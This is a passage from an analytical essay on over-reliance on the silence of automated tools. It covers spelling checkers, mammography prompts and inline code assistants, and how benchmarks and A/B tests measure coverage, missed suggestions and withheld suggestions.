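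The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. The four groups averaged about 16 people each, and with only five unflagged errors in the letter, each miss changed a student's score by a fifth. The published account also leaves out how the researchers decided who would have checking on. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported averages for the 33 undergraduates that differ in the same direction: strong writers averaged 5 errors without the software and 16 with it, while weak writers averaged 12.3 and 17. Those figures must come from a different count, since the letter in the full study had only 15 planted items.

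Word's checker clearly helped with the typing mistakes it marked correctly. Galletta's team planted equal numbers of the three types of item, but in an ordinary letter most of the faults might be mistakes of that kind. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people should switch their checkers off.

Word 2003 was also a poor grammar checker by today's standards. In a test that Galletta's team cites, it found only six of 20 common grammar errors, and its suggestions were wrong for two of the six. A checker built on a modern language model would probably catch both "rolls" and "role-out" and leave fewer errors overall, but writers might be more likely to miss each one that remained. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) summarises visual search research that has repeatedly found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and the same may be true of proofreading.

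Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, had 47 people each use two versions of a simulated spelling checker that highlighted words without suggesting corrections. In an easy passage with 13 misspellings, the sensitive version marked all 13 but also nine correct words. The selective version wrongly marked only three words but missed six misspellings. Both versions made nine mistakes, but six of the selective version's were silent.

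On the easy passages, the stronger editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive version, while the weaker editors did better with the selective one. The stronger editors apparently found it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to catch an error the checker hadn't marked. The pattern is fragile, since it appeared with only one of the two measures of ability and hardly at all in difficult passages. The experiment also had no condition without a checker, so it can't show whether the missing marks made anyone less careful or just left them more errors to find.

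Gadala and colleagues doubt that laziness fully explains why strong users lose more. A strong writer may be unsure about "role-out" and take the missing mark as a sign that it is correct. A weak writer would never have questioned it, so the missing mark makes no difference. They cite a later study of mammography, X-ray screening for breast cancer, that is consistent with this account. In that study, computer prompts reduced detection of hard-to-detect cancers only among the more able readers of the X-rays.

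### Why the user doesn't find out

Each time Word marks a real error, the writer corrects it and has one more reason to trust the checker. But if Word misses an error, a writer who relies on the checker doesn't learn the correct spelling or find out that the checker failed.

Suppose a writer makes 100 errors and the checker marks 60 of them. If the writer finds the other 40 unaided, they can see that the checker caught 60%. If the writer finds only 10, they know of 70 errors, and the checker seems to have caught 60 of those, or 86%. The writer may then reasonably decide to proofread less. If they now find only two of the 40, the checker seems to have caught 60 of 62, or 97%, and proofreading seems even less necessary.

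In general, if the checker marks a share d of all errors and the writer notices a share r of the rest, the apparent success rate is

d / [d + (1 − d)r].

As r falls towards zero, this approaches 100% for any checker that catches anything. The writer trusts the checker more because the evidence against it disappears.

Someone else can break the loop, for example a colleague who points out the mistake in a letter already sent. Galletta's team cites other researchers' suggestion that a checker loses credibility when a user later finds a misspelling it missed. But the team also cites a study of car navigation in which error rates as high as 30% did not seem to destroy drivers' trust, so an occasional correction may not be enough to break the loop.

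Gadala's experiment partly supports the idea that users can't see how a checker affects their accuracy. When 35 participants said at the end which version of the checker they preferred, they were not significantly more likely to pick the one with which they had made fewer errors. This was also true of better spellers and of people for whom the difference between versions was large. Nobody had told participants how many errors they had left, so they had only their own impressions to go on.

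### Cancers the computer did not mark

Researchers can study omission errors more closely in mammography because they know from biopsies and later screening which images contained cancer. Alberdi and colleagues studied a British trial of a tool that places prompts on suspicious areas of a mammogram. The tool was meant to draw attention to features a reader might overlook, not to judge whether a feature was cancer.

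They put together 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and deliberately included many cancers the tool had missed. Twenty professional readers who knew the tool from the earlier trial examined the cases with its prompts. Nineteen other readers then examined the same cases without the prompts. The table shows how often each group correctly recalled a patient with cancer for further tests.

| What the tool had done | Number of cancers | With the tool | Without the tool |
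|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding them raises the figures for unmarked cancers to 33% with the tool and 54% without it, which is still a large gap.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of readers. Alberdi and colleagues planned the second group only after seeing the first group's surprisingly poor results, so they could not assign readers at random. Readers with the tool also did nine points worse on the cancers it had marked correctly. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects who was in each group, the tool's silence could account for only about 16 of the 25 points in the bottom row.

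Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways silence could have done this. Readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly and never seen the cancer. Or they may have seen something ambiguous and taken the missing prompt as a sign that it was harmless, which would mean they were using the tool for diagnosis, a purpose it was not designed for. Similarly, a writer may skim past "role-out", or may notice it and decide that Word would have marked it if it were wrong.

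The readers' answers to a questionnaire are perhaps the best evidence for the feedback loop. The tool missed two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third in the earlier trial. Of the ten readers who returned the questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five thought its prompts were more useful this time because fewer were distracting. At least some professionals thought a less sensitive tool was a better one, though ten people are too few to establish how common this mistake is.

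These findings do not show that prompts do more harm than good overall. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a tool marked only 16 of 31 cancers, yet 19 radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of cancer cases with its help and 32.2% without it. They also recalled more healthy patients with the tool, 23.9% compared with 16.9%. In the British trial, prompts did not significantly change average accuracy. Alberdi and colleagues looked for harm in cases the tool got wrong and found it, but an average over all cases can hide such harm.

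Showing nothing may also be less harmful than showing an explicit all-clear. Patterson and Kunar asked 152 people without medical training to look for simulated cancers in mammograms. Each person viewed 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer, and a simulated tool flagged 20 of those 30. On images it had not flagged, the tool displayed nothing in two experiments and "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two.

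People missed more cancers overall when every image carried a message. The gap in misses between unflagged and flagged cancers, which Patterson and Kunar use to measure over-reliance, was also larger. People missed the fewest cancers when the tool displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. However, when the tool's only message was "Cancer Likely", people missed more of the cancers it flagged than of those it didn't, and the researchers can't explain why. The experiments had no group without a tool, so they compare silence with reassurance but not with working alone.

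Over-reliance on silence could be weaker or stronger in writing than in mammography. In standard practice, a radiologist examines the image before switching the prompts on. An inline checker marks text during typing, so many writers never see their text without its marks, and silence has more chance to influence them. But a radiologist has to reach a decision about every image, and Alberdi's tool placed about two prompts on an average case, so an image with none stood out. Most words in a document have no mark, and a writer may not think about them at all. Writers also know what they meant to say, although this can make their own mistakes harder to see. The mammography studies are good evidence that people can treat silence as advice, but they are a poor guide to how often writers do so.

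### Waiting for a suggestion

With a suggester such as code completion, over-reliance takes a different form. The user may stop typing and wait for help that never comes.

There is little direct evidence for this. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* mentions that users sometimes adjust their typing speed to match suggestions in code editors, but the study it cites tracked people's eyes as they typed search queries. Feedback from Meta's programmers is more relevant. They were evidently willing to wait briefly, since they were content with suggestions that arrived within 300 to 500 milliseconds but would not accept delays of more than a second. The acceptance rate fell as delays grew.

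Short waits add up when most of them end without a suggestion. In JetBrains' editors, as described earlier, 100 model calls lead to about 31 displayed suggestions and 10 acceptances. A programmer who paused for an extra second at each call would spend 100 seconds waiting, or 10 seconds for every accepted suggestion. Each accepted suggestion would have to save more than 10 seconds of typing to make up for the waiting, not counting the time spent reading. The actual wait per accepted suggestion would be a little shorter, because some suggestions go unshown only because the programmer keeps typing, and pausing would let those appear.

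Unlike a writer with a spelling checker, this programmer gets feedback, because a line that stays blank after a pause shows that no suggestion came. People should therefore learn to wait less when silence is frequent. Meta's engineers worried about an extreme case, in which a tool offers accurate suggestions so rarely that developers stop caring about it. Occasional, unpredictable suggestions are probably the most likely to keep people waiting, because any pause might produce one. That is conjecture, but it fits the frustration of the Meta programmers who couldn't tell whether a longer suggestion was coming.

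Next edit suggestions could cause the same kind of over-reliance as the checker. Suppose a programmer adds a parameter to a function called in five places, and the assistant proposes updates to four of the calls. The programmer may assume that the fifth needs no change. In a language such as Java, the compiler would normally reject the outdated call, and the programmer would learn within minutes that the assistant had missed it. In Python, the fault may not appear until that line runs, perhaps months later on a customer's computer. If the feedback loop works as described, programmers should come to trust the assistant's silence too much mainly in code with few automatic checks. Researchers could test this by counting the outdated calls that remain with the assistant on and off.

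### What users can do without the tool

Over-reliance would matter more if it also eroded the skills people need when the tool misses something. Fleming (2019) tested this by comparing autocorrect with a spelling checker in *Tools That Teach Too*, a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Merced.

In the first of five studies, 18 students copied three passages containing 27 misspelled words and tried to correct them. They did this first without help, then with either Word's autocorrect or its spelling checker, then without help again. In the last round, the spelling checker group made 36.9% fewer errors than the autocorrect group, after adjusting for first-round scores. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 57%.

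Spelling checker users may have learned more because they had to choose the correction themselves, but they also saw more correct spellings than autocorrect users did. Fleming found that every autocorrect user still had at least two errors in their text while the tool was on, whereas most spelling checker users had none. Autocorrect had either left those words alone or replaced them with the wrong ones. In the next three studies, Fleming arranged for both tools to supply nearly all the right spellings, and the spelling checker's advantage was no longer statistically reliable.

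The tool's failures, rather than its automatic corrections, therefore seem to have held the first autocorrect group back. When the tool doesn't flag an error, the writer gets no correction to learn from.

Fleming found no sign that either tool made people worse at spelling. In the third study, which used 60 difficult words, people who had practised with a tool later spelled roughly 80% to 125% more words correctly than people who had practised without one. But the group without a tool never saw the right answers, and the final test came straight after practice. The result shows that both tools can teach spelling in a single session, but the study didn't test the effects of relying on autocorrect for years.

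The fifth study, with 126 people, found that copying a correctly spelled passage taught people roughly as much as using either tool. The only experimental design that clearly did better than copying displayed the right spelling but made people edit the misspelled word themselves. Highlighting the words that autocorrect had changed was not reliably better than copying.

### When relying on silence is reasonable

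An omission error is a mistake about a particular word or image, but the habit of trusting silence that led to it may still be a good one. Alberdi and colleagues make this point about their own results, citing Meyer's finding that ignoring a danger because no warning sounded can be worthwhile, depending on the circumstances. In their study, readers with the tool made the correct decision 94% of the time on healthy cases with no prompts, compared with 88% for readers without it, so trusting the tool's silence spared some healthy women an unnecessary recall.

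Relying on silence mainly saves a writer time. The checker in the previous section left 40 faulty sentences among 895 unmarked ones. Suppose careful proofreading takes five seconds a sentence and finds 70% of the faults. Proofreading all the unmarked sentences would take about 75 minutes and find 28 faults, or one every 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Without a checker, the same writer would read 1,000 sentences, 100 of them faulty, and find a fault about every 71 seconds. The checker makes each minute of proofreading less than half as productive, so it makes sense for the writer to do less of it.

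How much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do. Few people would spend nearly three minutes to remove one slip from a message to a friend, but many would for a job application, and a lawyer certainly should for a contract. The strong writers in Galletta's experiment may have applied a standard that is reasonable for everyday writing to a task whose whole point was to find errors.

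This defence works only if the writer knows roughly how many faults the checker misses, which the feedback loop keeps the writer from seeing. A writer who thinks the checker catches 97% of errors when it catches 60% will skip proofreading that would have been worth the time. A good speller could correct that estimate with fairly little effort by occasionally reading a page closely and counting the errors the checker left unmarked, but a poor speller would need someone else to read the page.

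## Test sets that score silence

Most code completion benchmarks give a model some code with a gap in it and score what it writes there. *Balancing Latency and Accuracy of Code Completion via Local-Cloud Model Cascading* (2026) describes a typical one. It cuts 999 statements from 93 projects at a random character, and the right answer is always some code. It scores each answer by exact match and by edit similarity, which measures how closely two texts resemble each other.

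An exact-match score gives zero to both a wrong guess and an empty answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being right on each of 100 statements. It scores about five points if it guesses every time and none if it stays silent. In an editor where reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting one saves 12, the same guesses would take 300 seconds to read and save 60 seconds of typing. Edit similarity rewards guessing even more, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one gets partial credit.

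Benchmarks that run the code have the same limitation. Augmented HumanEval, which the Microsoft teams use for Copilot, removes a span of code and runs unit tests on the model's replacement. A model that leaves the gap empty will normally fail, even if nobody could have guessed what belonged there.

*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem in knowledge editing, which updates individual facts in a language model. The main benchmarks contain only questions about facts that have an update, so a system that declines to use an update can only lose points. The paper's remedy is to delete the relevant update for half the questions, so that declining is the right response to those. This is harder to do for code completion, because deleting code makes a suggestion harder to get right, but no change to a file guarantees that the programmer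 wants no suggestion.

A test set made up only of moments that call for silence would be no better, because a model that never suggests anything would get a perfect score.

### Coverage and risk

Selective prediction is the study of models that can decline to answer. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1957. It uses two measures:

- Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers.
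- Risk is the error rate among the cases it answers.

If a model answers only when its confidence is high, its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) falls. Its risk (the error rate on those answers) also falls, provided that its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user choose the risk and then found the corresponding coverage. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the model answered for just under 60% of the pictures. For those pictures, their method could guarantee with 99.9% probability that the right label would be missing from the model's top five guesses at most 2% of the time.

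Chow calculated the best threshold from the penalties for errors and for declining to answer. According to *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification* (2019), El-Yaniv and Wiener later objected that the penalty for declining is often hard to quantify, and studied the trade-off between coverage and risk without using one. Anyone setting a display threshold for an inline assistant faces the same difficulty.

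Every photograph has a right label, so a perfect image classifier would have 100% coverage and no risk. Programmers often want no suggestion, so a perfect inline assistant's coverage would equal the share of moments when they do want one. Higher coverage would mean interruptions, and lower coverage would mean missed suggestions.

### Two systems over 1,000 moments

Suppose two assistants, A and B, are tested on the same 1,000 pauses in typing. At 300 of them, the user would accept the right suggestion, and at the other 700 the user wants nothing. A shows 600 suggestions and the user accepts 240. B shows 200 and the user accepts 160. The last column is for an assistant that never shows anything.

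| | A | B | Always silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 80% | Undefined |
| Missed suggestions (share of the 300 wanted) | 20% | 47% | 100% |
| Correct silence (share of the 700 unwanted) | 49% | 94% | 100% |
| Net time saved if reading takes 3 seconds | 18 minutes | 22 minutes | None |
| Net time saved if reading takes 1 second | 38 minutes | 29 minutes | None |

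B has a much higher acceptance rate, but it misses 140 suggestions the user would have accepted, while A misses only 60. The last two rows assume that each accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds of typing. If reading a suggestion takes c seconds, A saves 240 × 12 − 600c seconds and B saves 160 × 12 − 200c. A therefore saves more time for users who read a suggestion in under 2.4 seconds, and B saves more for slower readers.

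A shows 400 more suggestions than B and gains 80 more acceptances, a rate of 20%. Each accepted suggestion saves 12 seconds, so the extra suggestions are worthwhile only if reading one takes less than 20% of that, or 2.4 seconds. A and B could even be the same model with two different thresholds.

Real reading times don't settle which is better. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *From Guessing to Placeholding* that users spent an average of 3.3 seconds reading and editing an ordinary suggestion, based on 1.2 million live interactions. That is above 2.4 seconds, which favors B, but it includes editing, so reading alone may well have taken less than 2.4 seconds. The suggestions were also short, about 11 tokens on average, and might not save 12 seconds each.

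The example also shows that a system can be better at staying silent when it should without its silences being more reliable. B is correctly silent at 94% of the moments when a suggestion is unwanted, but 660 of its 800 silences (82.5%) are correct, compared with 340 of A's 400 (85%). A user who takes silence to mean there was nothing useful to suggest would be wrong slightly more often with B than with A.

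*ActReview* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written peer reviews, combines the two sides into a single score called balanced accuracy. It averages how often the model makes a claim when one is needed and how often it makes none when none is needed. On this measure, B would score 74%, A 64% and the silent assistant 50%.

Balanced accuracy avoids rewarding an assistant that is always silent, but it also makes an unstated assumption about how much an interruption matters relative to a missed suggestion. The 300 wanted suggestions and the 700 unwanted moments each make up half of the score, so avoiding one interruption counts for 3/7 as much as showing one wanted suggestion. If a wanted suggestion saves 12 seconds of typing, that weighting is right only if reading a suggestion takes 3.6 seconds. Balanced accuracy would therefore rank B above A even for a user who reads a suggestion in one second and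 would save nine more minutes with A. Publishing both rates lets readers choose their own weighting.

### Tests with wanted and unwanted suggestions

Duvvur and colleagues built a test set by hand for the Copilot model that suggests jumps to distant lines, using common editing tasks such as renaming a function and updating its documentation. Each example records the line where the programmer should go next, which in a sizeable minority of examples is the current line. The team measured accuracy on jumping and on staying put separately, so a model that jumped constantly could not make up for it by getting the real jumps right.

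The tests in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* cover more kinds of edit. In the Simulation Tests, a program replays a recorded workspace and requests a suggestion from the model. The cases fall into three groups, called MustHave, NiceToHave and MustAvoid. People wrote reference suggestions for each case and scored them 0 for bad, 0.1 for acceptable or 1 for good. If the model's suggestion matches none of the references, a language model scores it, using the references as examples.

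A model passes a MustAvoid case if it scores at least 0.1. A harmless edit could also pass, so the model doesn't have to stay silent. A model that always returned nothing would presumably pass every MustAvoid case but score zero on MustHave. The table compares the unified model with its predecessor, which handled nearby and distant edits but had no special training for completion. The published totals combine MustHave and NiceToHave.

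| | Earlier model | Unified model |
|---|---|---|
| MustAvoid cases passed, first test set | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| MustAvoid cases passed, second test set | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| MustHave and NiceToHave points, first test set | 51.7 of 77 | 52.8 of 77 |
| MustHave and NiceToHave points, second test set | 45.6 of 79 | 48.5 of 79 |
| No-edit ratio | 55.46% | 47.10% |

The no-edit ratio is the share of empty responses on the curated set of situations mentioned in the first section. It measures coverage but not risk, because nobody has labelled which of those situations called for an edit. Taken alone, the fall from 55% to 47% could mean that the unified model interrupts more or that it misses fewer needed edits. The MustAvoid scores didn't fall, so the model apparently suggested edits more often without making more of the mistakes that the team had collected, though it might have made new ones.

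Copilot's replay of recorded moments relies on how users reacted at the time instead of labels written for the test. In a third of the moments, the user accepted an earlier model's suggestion. In another third, the user rejected one, and in the rest, the earlier model proposed no edit.

The main measure of restraint is the rate at which a new model returns nothing where the user had rejected a suggestion, divided by the rate at which it does so where the user had accepted one. A model that abstained at random, or always, would score about 1. The earlier model scored 2.23 after reinforcement learning (see the section on training), so it could partly distinguish the two cases.

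However, the ratio doesn't measure how many useful suggestions the user loses. A model that dropped 20% of the accepted suggestions and 44.6% of the rejected ones would score 2.23, as would one that dropped 40% and 89.2%, but the second would withhold twice as many useful suggestions. The third set of moments can't be used to count missed suggestions either, because users saw nothing there to accept or reject. And a user who rejected one suggestion might have welcomed a better one at the same moment, so silence there could still be a miss.

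Xu and colleagues use a simpler pair of scores for ByteDance's diffusion model. Act is the share of the 122 moments that needed an edit where the model made the correct one. Stay is the share of the 278 moments that needed no edit where the model made none. The table also includes the average of the two scores and a hypothetical model that never edits.

| Model | Act | Stay | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
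| ByteDance's diffusion model | 50.0% | 96.4% | 73.2% |
| ByteDance's previous model | 45.9% | 91.7% | 68.8% |
| Mercury-Coder, a rival diffusion model | 32.0% | 54.3% | 43.1% |
| No edits at all | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

On average, Mercury-Coder does worse than a model that does nothing. The comparison is harsh because Act requires the right edit, so a model gets no credit for correctly recognising that the programmer wanted help. It is still a useful check on any published pair of scores, since a model that does nothing would rank first on Stay alone.

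The diffusion model made five more correct edits on Act than its predecessor, a difference that could easily be chance. Its gain on Stay is more convincing, since unwanted edits fell from 23 to 10. But it was no better at leaving users' recent changes alone. In a separate test of 200 moments just after the user had changed something, where showing nothing would also have been safe, it wrongly undid the change 20 times, compared with 18 for the previous model.

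### Whether the scores predict live results

A test set is useful to a product team only if the models that do well on it also do well with users. The Microsoft teams checked this for 20 candidate models that had completed live experiments, about half of them versions of the earlier model and the rest versions of the unified one. For each group they calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and measure how similarly two scores rank the candidates. In the table, retained text is the number of accepted characters that users had not undone 30 seconds after accepting them.

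| Offline score | Live result | Earlier model | Unified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MustHave and NiceToHave points | Accepted suggestions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| MustHave and NiceToHave points | Dismissed suggestions | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Replay: acceptable edits per unacceptable edit | Dismissed suggestions | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Number of no-edit responses | Retained text | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Replay: no edit where the user had accepted one | Retained text | 0.35 | −0.26 |

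None of the published correlations was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Candidates that gave no-edit responses more often tended to have slightly more retained text among versions of the earlier model, but slightly less among versions of the unified model. The same pattern appeared when the teams measured retained text after five minutes.

This is weak evidence that the tests are useless, because the study could have detected only very strong links. With ten candidates, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The candidates had also done well enough offline to be chosen for a live experiment, so their scores probably varied less than those of all the models the teams trained. Retained text is also a doubtful measure of restraint, since it counts how much code users keep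 but doesn't account for interruptions.

In the second row of the table, candidates that scored higher on wanted edits tended to have more suggestions dismissed in live use, but hardly any more accepted. The teams think this part of the test may partly reflect how often a model makes suggestions, so a team that chose models by this score alone could end up with the one that makes the most. The replay looks more promising, because a better ratio of acceptable to unacceptable edits went with fewer dismissals in both groups. But for the unified model, the plausible range for that correlation ran from −0.92 to 0.34, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or positive.

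The teams published 18 pairs of measures, but none includes the MustAvoid score or the replay's ratio of dropped rejections to dropped acceptances. These two scores most directly measure whether a tool stays silent at the right times, so it is still unknown whether they predict anything in live use.

Results from other products are mixed. Reinforcement learning improved live use of Duvvur and colleagues' model and also raised its offline scores. Zhu and colleagues trained models to leave a marked blank wherever they couldn't predict a detail, such as the upper limit of a loop. This reduced the estimated editing effort in offline tests, and the time users spent reading and editing fell by 31% in a live experiment.

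At ByteDance, however, the diffusion model's better Act and Stay scores came with almost no change in the acceptance rate, which was 24.0% compared with 23.8% for the previous model. Users did accept 9.6% more lines of code, but the new model was also much faster, which could explain the difference. The acceptance rate left out suggestions that users rejected almost immediately, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of making fewer bad suggestions.

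A model can also score well despite obvious faults. In the second round of live experiments on Copilot's earlier model, two candidates met the numerical standards offline and with users. The team's further testing then showed that these models made suggestions too often, put new code in the wrong place and duplicated existing lines. After this experience, the teams created the replay benchmark and a short list of cases that every candidate should get right.

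### Who decides that silence was right

Every test in this section depends on someone deciding when the tool should have stayed silent. The product team chooses the MustAvoid cases, largely from bad suggestions its members have noticed. These cases are clear and worth preventing, but they are probably more blatant than the average unwanted suggestion. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 278 quiet moments. Copilot's replay uses the user's recorded reaction, which is closer to real use but includes cases where people dismissed a good suggestion because they were busy.

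Outside annotators can agree well on the narrower question of whether the surrounding code determines a missing detail. Zhu and colleagues had professional annotators use this test to check whether each blank in their test set was necessary, and had them cross-check part of one another's work. The annotators' agreement was 0.80 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not judge whether a programmer would have wanted a suggestion at that moment, and programmers' feedback to GitHub showed that they disagree about this.

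Steenhoek and Abdullaev (2026), in *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness*, point out that the same programmer may want several changes in advance when repeating a familiar pattern, but only help with the current statement when working through delicate logic. A single label for each moment therefore can't be right for everyone. A test set could instead label each moment separately for each level of eagerness, so that the same distant edit would be MustAvoid at the lowest level and NiceToHave at the highest.

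Language models increasingly judge the answers because people can't review thousands of them from every candidate. The Microsoft teams also use the judge from Copilot's training to score most of the offline tests. If this judge scores silence too highly, training will make Copilot's model stay silent more often, and the model will then get higher test scores for doing so.

The teams compared the judge with real users' recorded reactions. An AI agent examined samples of the cases where the two agreed or disagreed, rewrote the judge's instructions and repeated the process for 24 rounds. The judge's wrongful failures fell by 8.4% and its wrongful passes by 1.1%. But the replay uses the same recordings, so it isn't an independent check. The teams don't give separate figures for how well the judge assesses silence.

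Augmented HumanEval avoids this problem by relying on unit tests, but it can't score silence. A program can detect an empty answer without a judge, but deciding whether silence was right is harder, because a language model judge has no better access to the programmer's intentions than the model it is grading. It can judge whether silence was reasonable given the code on the screen, but only the programmer knows whether a suggestion would have been welcome. A team could ask some programmers about a random sample of silent moments while the work was still fresh in their minds. Those answers would be most useful as a test of the judge if the team never used them to tune it.

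## Measuring withheld suggestions in live use

Ordinary usage data can show when a tool displayed a bad suggestion but not when it withheld a good one, because users can't accept or reject a suggestion they never saw. Mozannar and colleagues tested their filter on suggestions that Copilot had already displayed, which is the only reason they could count the accepted suggestions it would have hidden. Once a filter is running, new logs omit the suggestions it withholds, which developers would need in order to check it.

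### How a filter distorts its own training data

This is called the selective labels problem. A bank knows every loan applicant's income and credit history, but it learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow. Their proof is about decisions like lending, but its example can be adapted to an inline assistant. Suppose 90% of the assistant's suggestions are whole lines, 10% are single words, and users would accept all of them. The filter has one adjustable number, which sets how strongly it favors single words, and even its slight initial preference hides every whole line. Users accept all the single-word suggestions they see, so retraining on those reactions pushes the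 preference to its maximum. Retraining on reactions to all the suggestions would have removed the preference. The acceptance rate is 100%, even though the filter hides nine out of ten suggestions that users want.

A real filter with hundreds of inputs is unlikely to fail so completely, but a milder version of the problem occurs in practice. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payments company Stripe trained a model to block fraudulent card payments and retrained it a year later with the same method and the same kinds of input. The new model was much worse. Manapat attributes most of the decline to the old model having blocked the payments needed to train the new one, rather than to criminals changing their tactics.

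JetBrains avoids the problem by briefly switching its filters off while it collects training data. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that leaves the filter on. It assumes upper and lower limits for how likely each rejected case was to turn out well, and trains the model against the worst possibility within those limits. In a lending simulation, the resulting model performed nearly as well as one trained with every outcome known. An assistant's developers could try this method, since they can log the features of a hidden suggestion even though users never react to it. But they would need believable limits on how often users would have accepted hidden suggestions, and the most direct way to estimate those limits is to show users some of the suggestions.

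### Displaying a random share of hidden suggestions

Manapat's solution is to let through a small random share of the payments the model would block and observe the outcomes. If the share is 5%, each payment let through represents 20 that the model would have blocked.

The same method works for suggestions. Suppose an assistant generates 10,000 suggestions in a week and its filter would hide 6,000 of them. The developers show a random 5% of those 6,000 anyway.

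| | Filter would display | Filter would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions generated | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Suggestions users saw | 4,000 | 300 |
| Suggestions users accepted | 1,600 | 18 |
| Weight of each acceptance | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated number users wanted | 1,600 | 360 |

The filter on its own would therefore miss about 360 of the 1,960 suggestions that users wanted, or 18%. About 94% of its silences would be correct. Both figures are uncertain because they rest on only 18 acceptances. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 230 to 560 missed suggestions, or 13% to 26% of those wanted. The interval would be wider if most of the 300 suggestions went to a few users, because one person's reactions tend to be similar.

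The estimate takes little of users' time. If reading a suggestion takes 3 seconds and accepting one saves 12, as in earlier examples, the 300 extra suggestions take users a total of 15 minutes to read and save them nearly 4 minutes of typing. Stripe has to let some real fraud through to get its information, and Manapat imagines a risk team setting a monthly budget for it.

The filter can miss 360 suggestions without being too strict. With those reading and typing times, a suggestion is worth displaying only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%, and users accepted just 6% of those the filter would have hidden. The threshold would be too high only if users accepted more than 25% of the suggestions just below it. Manapat therefore recommends sampling most heavily near the threshold, where the right decision is least certain.

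For example, if 1,000 of the 6,000 hidden suggestions scored just below the threshold, the developers could display 20% of those and 2% of the other 5,000, which again makes 300. The threshold would be about right if users accepted 44 of the 200 suggestions near it (22%), but too strict if they accepted 80 (40%). However, the estimated total would be less precise, because each acceptance among the low-scoring suggestions now represents 50.

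The assistant has to log the probability of showing each suggestion, since the weights depend on it. Developers can then use the same weights to train the next filter without switching off the current one.

This scheme is harder to apply to some kinds of silence. When a trigger model blocks a request, there is no suggestion to display, so the assistant would have to call the language model for a random share of blocked requests. When the language model returns no edit, the developers would have to make it propose its best edit anyway. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor's training method relies on letting the model behave randomly, so it may already produce some data of this kind. Companies should not display a random 5% of the suggestions that their content rules block, because these can contain passwords and slurs.

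Unofficial Google Data Science's *Causality in machine learning* (2017) describes the reverse experiment, in which a system randomly leaves out stories it would have recommended. In an editor, this would show how long people take to write code without a suggestion they would normally have seen. It would help measure the value of displayed suggestions, but it wouldn't identify useful ones that the tool normally withholds.

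The same post distinguishes between randomising a system's decisions and randomising the inputs to them. Showing hidden suggestions at random randomises the decisions. Giving some users a lower threshold for a month would be closer to randomising the inputs. It would also be more realistic, because those users would have time to adjust their habits, but suggestions with very low scores would still never appear.

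No maker of an inline assistant appears to have published an estimate of this kind. Manual requests offer a rougher guide. In the test data that de Moor and colleagues collected at Delft, more than a quarter of requests were manual. Users accepted about half of the resulting suggestions, compared with under 3% of the automatic ones. Each accepted manual request represents a suggestion that the user wanted but the plugin had not offered. Many of these were probably withheld by a simple rule that allowed automatic suggestions only after certain characters, such as a full stop. The count is a minimum because it leaves out users who wanted a suggestion but didn't think to request one.

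### Why the acceptance rate rises when a tool shows less

If an assistant hid half its suggestions at random, its acceptance rate would stay the same. The rate rises whenever the hidden suggestions are less likely than average to be accepted, so a rise is very weak evidence that the assistant is hiding the right ones.

Suppose users accept 30 of every 100 suggestions. A new filter hides 50 of the 100, including 10 that users would have accepted. Users now accept 20 of the remaining 50, so the acceptance rate rises from 30% to 40% while the number of accepted suggestions falls by a third. An assistant could push its rate close to 100% by showing only closing brackets that it predicts with high confidence.

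The number of accepted suggestions per user is more revealing. If this number is lower for the group with the filter in an A/B experiment, the filter is probably hiding some suggestions that people wanted, and evaluators can infer this without knowing which ones.

GitHub has published three such comparisons for the 2025 releases of its next edit model, each against the version in use at the time. Cursor has published one for its Tab model. The hide rate is how often developers dismiss a suggestion from the screen. The last column is the change in suggestions displayed multiplied by the change in acceptance rate.

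| Release | Suggestions displayed | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4.5% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | Not published | +1% |

Of GitHub's three releases, the November one raised the acceptance rate most, but users may have accepted slightly fewer suggestions than before. The April release raised the rate least and had by far the largest gain in accepted suggestions. Neither company gives sample sizes or margins of error, so the small changes in the last column could be due to chance.

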